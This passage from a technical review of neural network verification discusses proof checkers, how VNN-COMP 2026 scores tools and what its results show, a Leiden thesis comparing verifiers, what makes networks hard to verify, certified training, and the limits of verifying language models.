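The checker has to be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) addresses this with a separate checker written in Imandra, a language that also supports proofs about programs. It also proves the version of the Farkas lemma that the checker needs. If the certificate uses exact fractions, as in *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational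 Certificates*, nobody has to trust the solver that found its weights.

Such a certificate can expose a bug in the search, but it describes the network in exact arithmetic, so it does not account for rounding in the deployed network. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal for the competition.

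## How the tools compare and how far they scale

Published tests of verifiers are hard to compare because they use different networks, radii, time limits and hardware. The annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs all the tools on the same problems. Its results show which tools do best on those problems, but they are less reliable for judging which tool suits a new network or how large a network anyone can verify.

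### How the competition scores tools

A competition problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related problems, such as 100 images for one classifier. Networks are stored in a common file format called ONNX, and properties in another called VNN-LIB. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon servers, and each team chooses one of three server types that cost about the same. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on a server with a GPU and 32 virtual processors, and the other three ran on a server with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

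The time limits for a benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for an incorrect result. The organisers divide its points by the highest total any tool got on that benchmark and multiply by 100. On ACAS Xu, for example, three tools solved all 186 problems and scored 100. NeuralSAT solved 183 and scored 98.4, while nnenum also solved 183 but gave one incorrect result and scored 90.3. A tool's final score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks.

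Every benchmark has the same weight, so a problem in a small benchmark counts for more. The control benchmark cersyve has 12 problems and safeNLP has 1,080, so each cersyve problem counts 90 times as much. Speed does not affect the score as long as the tool finishes within the time limit. On the first ACAS Xu problem, nnenum took 1 second and NNV took 98, and both earned 10 points.

A tool with a negative total on a benchmark scores zero there, which limits how much errors can lower its overall score. NeuralSAT scored zero on two benchmarks because of incorrect results. If it had returned "unknown" in those cases, it would have gained about 140 points and finished third instead of fourth.

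### The 2026 results

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 problems. The table shows eight of the 13 tools. The results come from Ladner and colleagues, and the 2025 rankings come from Kaulen and colleagues.

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
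| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | – | 7 | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems and Vibecheck 92%. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built with the AI coding tool Claude Code, combines mostly known techniques, including bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. More than half of its 65-point deficit came from one benchmark of traffic sign classifiers, where it found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36.

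SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal baseline, solved 1,551 problems (46%) and found about a quarter as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. Of the problems it solved, 823 came from safeNLP. On the other benchmarks, it solved 32%, compared with 91% for α,β-CROWN. But on a set of malware classifiers, it solved 149 of 150 problems, one more than Vibecheck. SuperSimple is partly meant to identify benchmarks that have become this easy.

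The 2025 competition evaluated seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks. The scores from the two years are not comparable, because the problems changed and each score depends on the best competitor. Changes in rank are also hard to interpret. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth, yet its entries for both years list the same version of the software. If the listing is correct, it fell because of the new benchmarks and stronger competitors. PyRAT stayed third but moved from a server without a GPU to one with a GPU.

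### Who chooses the problems

Competitors have a lot of influence over what VNN-COMP measures. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the tool participants vote for it. Teams with a tool in the 2026 competition proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of those 13, one of them with outside collaborators. Both general chairs also develop competing tools, but the organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, so anyone can check the scores.

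Developers tend to propose networks that their own tool can handle, and other tools may not yet support them. About half of α,β-CROWN's 530-point lead over PyRAT came from the seven benchmarks proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. On those same seven, Vibecheck scored about two points more in total than α,β-CROWN, so the choice of benchmarks does not explain why α,β-CROWN beat Vibecheck overall.

Some benchmarks also leave out easy problems. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses small photographs in 100 classes, excludes images that plain CROWN bounds could verify. It includes some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the set, to help expose unsound tools. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the resulting problems, but that is not its success rate on all images. Removing easy problems makes it easier to tell good tools apart, but it also lowers their scores.

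Another benchmark selects problems by how long α,β-CROWN needs to solve them. For each of six networks, it includes three problems that α,β-CROWN could not solve in 1,000 seconds, three that took it between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and four that took it less than 100. α,β-CROWN still solved the most, 38 of the 60 problems to Vibecheck's 33, although this selection should put it at a disadvantage.

Developers also tune their tools for the competition. The competition limits tuning for individual problems by having proposers supply programs that generate them from a random seed, and in 2025 teams had to choose their settings before the final problems became public. Teams could still tune for each type of network. Someone verifying a new network has no such settings to start from, so the results may overstate how well a tool works outside the competition.

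### Different tools suit different networks

König (2025) tested this ordinary use in a chapter of the Leiden University thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*. König ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers from earlier research, 41 for MNIST digits and 38 for CIFAR-10 photographs. Each verifier had up to an hour per image, with 100 images per network. The five CPU tools ran on a single core with 3 GB of memory. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

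The table shows results for ReLU networks at radius 0.012, with 2,500 problems per dataset. The "only this tool" columns count problems that no other tool on the same kind of hardware solved.

| Tool | Hardware | Digits solved | Only this tool | Photographs solved | Only this tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
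| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| BaB | CPU | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |

The best tool for digits differed from the best for photographs on both CPUs and GPUs. Among the GPU tools, BaDNB ranked last on digits and first on photographs. Among the CPU tools, nnenum ranked second on digits and last on photographs.

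The number of problems that only one tool solved can understate its value, because two tools that solve the same problems both score zero, however many they solve. König therefore also computes the Shapley value, which is the average number of newly solved problems a tool adds, taken over every order of adding the tools. Suppose tool A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, and tool B solves 3 and 4. A adds three problems if it comes first and two if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.5, while B's is 1.5. By this measure, α,β-CROWN contributed the most of the GPU tools on digits, although it solved no problem there that the others could not.

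König concludes that the tools strongly complement one another, but the gain from combining them was modest. Running VeriNet and nnenum for half an hour each solved 1,817 digit problems, 18 more than VeriNet solved in a full hour. Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 photograph problems, 48 more than Neurify alone. The three GPU tools together solved 61 more digit problems and 32 more photograph problems than the best of them alone. The choice of tool mattered more, since α,β-CROWN solved 504 fewer photograph problems than BaDNB. For a new network, trying several tools on a few images and keeping the best one may therefore achieve most of the benefit.

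Some of these differences come from software compatibility rather than the verification methods. Many runs ended in errors because a tool could not read a network or did not support one of its operations, even though the networks were in the standard ONNX format. Neurify, for instance, failed on many digit networks because it accepts images only as arrays with two or four dimensions.

The tools' ranking also depends on the radius. On digits, Marabou was far behind most other CPU tools at small radii but matched or beat them at large ones. Across nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, it solved 784 digit problems that no other CPU tool solved. This was the highest such count of any CPU tool, although VeriNet solved many more problems in total.

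Giving the GPU tools more time helped little. To compare tools at equal cost, König cut the GPU tools' time limit by a factor of 46.9, from an hour to about 77 seconds. α,β-CROWN then solved 2,245 digit problems, down from 2,247, and 1,819 photograph problems, down from 1,828. BaDNB had a larger drop on phot ​graph problems, from 2,332 to 2,217.

In the 2022 competition, by contrast, α,β-CROWN did at least as well as the other GPU tools on nearly every problem, although Marabou solved 36 problems on convolutional networks that no other tool solved. König attributes the difference to the competition's smaller and less varied set of networks. Tuning is another likely reason, since the competition teams had adapted their tools, while the Leiden study used default settings.

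Most of the tools in the Leiden study came from the 2021 and 2022 competitions, so their ranking may have changed. In 2026, another tool solved more problems than α,β-CROWN on only two of the 24 regular benchmarks.

### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as these benchmarks from 2026 show.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
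|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| TLL, artificial test networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, binarised | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
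| LSNC-ReLU, drone controller | 275 | 6 | 27 seconds | 80 of 80 |

VGGNet-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, but α,β-CROWN proved all of its properties. Some of those properties let only one pixel change. Each neuron in the first layer of VGGNet-16 takes its input from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one pixel affects at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The rest keep their original values, which leaves little for the verifier to bound. Other properties in the benchmark let all the pixels change, and α,β-CROWN proved these too. Network size still affects memory use and the time each pass takes.

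LSNC-ReLU, which concerns the stability of a drone controller, has the smallest network in the table but was too hard for most tools. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 80 properties. Each proved 68 and found counterexamples for the other 12. The controller has to be stable over a substantial range of states, while many image problems involve only a small box around one input.

The kinds of operation in a network also affect how far verification scales. A transformer contains nonlinear operations that, unlike ReLU neurons, have no on and off states for the verifier to fix. Its attention layers compare parts of the input by multiplying pairs of values that both depend on the input, then turn the results into weights with softmax, which uses exponentials and a division. Each of these steps needs its own over-approximation. As with products in control systems, the verifier tightens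 the bounds by repeatedly splitting the ranges of the values.

The transformer benchmark uses simplified networks to keep verification manageable. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, far fewer than usual. They also use batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear function after training, instead of the usual layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input. The benchmark excludes images that were easy to verify, so the 123 proofs by α,β-CROWN are all for fairly hard problems.

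The traffic sign networks were harder still to prove robust. They are binarised, meaning many of their weights and neuron outputs can only be −1 or 1, so an arbitrarily small change to a neuron's sum can flip its output. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and all 36 problems that α,β-CROWN solved had counterexamples.

Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty. Suppose a neuron's sum z always lies between 0 and 2. The neuron is always on and outputs z. One can replace it with

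ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) + 1,

which also equals z but contains two unstable neurons. The Relusplitter benchmark uses changes of this kind, which turn stable neurons into unstable ones, to make old problems harder. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its problems, while PyRAT solved 94.

Letting more inputs vary usually makes a proof harder, as the earlier comparison of input and neuron splitting showed. A larger radius also makes a proof harder, because more neurons are unstable, but it makes a counterexample more likely and easier to find. The hardest problems therefore often lie near the largest radius at which the network is still robust. In the Leiden study, 94% of the digit problems that GPU tools solved at radius 0.012 ended in a proof, while 96% of the photograph problems ended in a counterexample. A tool may therefore solve many problems because it is good at showing that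 networks are not robust.

### Training networks to be verifiable

A developer who controls the training can make the later proof much easier. Ordinary training reduces the error on the training inputs, and adversarial training reduces it on altered inputs that an attack finds. Certified training reduces a guaranteed upper limit on the error over the whole perturbation region. The simplest version uses interval bound propagation (IBP), the interval calculation described earlier:

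1. For a training image, compute lower and upper limits on all the class scores when each pixel can move by up to ε.
2. Assume the worst case, in which the correct class gets its lower limit and every rival gets its upper limit.
3. Compute the loss for these scores and adjust the weights to reduce it.

The training thus penalises loose bounds as well as real weaknesses. We can see the effect by writing the example network with an adjustable weight w on x1:

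f(x1, x2) = ReLU(w·x1 + x2) − ReLU(w·x1 − x2) + 2.3.

The original network has w = 2. Its true minimum is 0.3, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.7. With w = 1, the true minimum is still 0.3 and the interval bound rises to match it, so the simplest method is enough for a proof. With w = 0, both rise to 1.3, but the network ignores x1, which would make it less accurate if x1 carried useful information.

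Certified training has the same drawback on real networks. The next table shows Ladner and colleagues' results for α,β-CROWN on the six image classifiers used in the competition's certified training benchmark. The tool had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images for each network. The last column shows what the result would be if every image that timed out were robust. TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes.

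| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
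| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The standard network trained for radius 8/255 has 26 percentage points lower ordinary accuracy and 31 points lower certified accuracy than the one trained for radius 2/255. Timeouts are less common at the larger radius, probably because training for a larger radius pushes the network harder towards tight bounds.

At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the verifier times out on too many images to show which is more robust. If the wide network is robust on every image where the verifier timed out, its true robust accuracy is 74.61%, which is higher than the standard network can reach.

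Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 timed out, and these alone used about 35 days of computing time. The benchmark's proposer argues that improvements in certified training have little practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares systematically tuned versions of old and new training methods on both ordinary and certified accuracy, since a method can easily improve one at the expense of the other. IBP and a close relative, CROWN-IBP, did much better than earlier papers had reported. At larger radii, progress had stalled, and some of the best trade-offs came from older methods. Part of the apparent progress in training methods may therefore reflect poorly tuned baselines.

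The paper also notes that few research groups have enough computing power to run a fair comparison. It recommends training networks that take little computation to verify, instead of raising time limits to certify a few more images.

### Language models

Most verified properties of language systems concern classification. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes several early methods. POPQORN handles recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, by enclosing their nonlinear operations between planes. Cert-RNN handles the same kind of network with zonotopes, which preserve more of the relations between values. DeepT extends certification to transformers.

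The safeNLP benchmark shows how little of a language system a current proof may cover. It uses two datasets, one of questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one of medical queries. Each sentence has variants, made by changing characters and words and by asking a language model to rephrase it. A second language model, Sentence-BERT, turns the variants into embeddings. The verifier must prove that a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing these embeddings.

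α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces its inputs. The creators suggest using such a classifier as a verified filter in front of a larger system. A proof would then help to guarantee that the filter recognises a certain kind of question, but not that the larger system answers it correctly.

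Generated text is harder to verify. A generative model picks each word from many thousands of candidates, and each word becomes part of the next input, so changing one word can alter everything that follows. A verifier could treat the choice of a single word as a classification and bound the margin. But a property such as "the answer contains no harmful advice" needs a precise mathematical definition before it can be verified.

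NeuralSAT's developers are working on the bounding part of this problem. Their ZonoGPT (2026), which Ladner and colleagues cite, is a step towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of simple sets, such as intervals or zonotopes, that a verifier uses for over-approximation. Better sets could make the bounds tighter, but someone would still have to define the property to prove. The 2026 competition had no benchmark for GPT models, so it did not compare tools on them.
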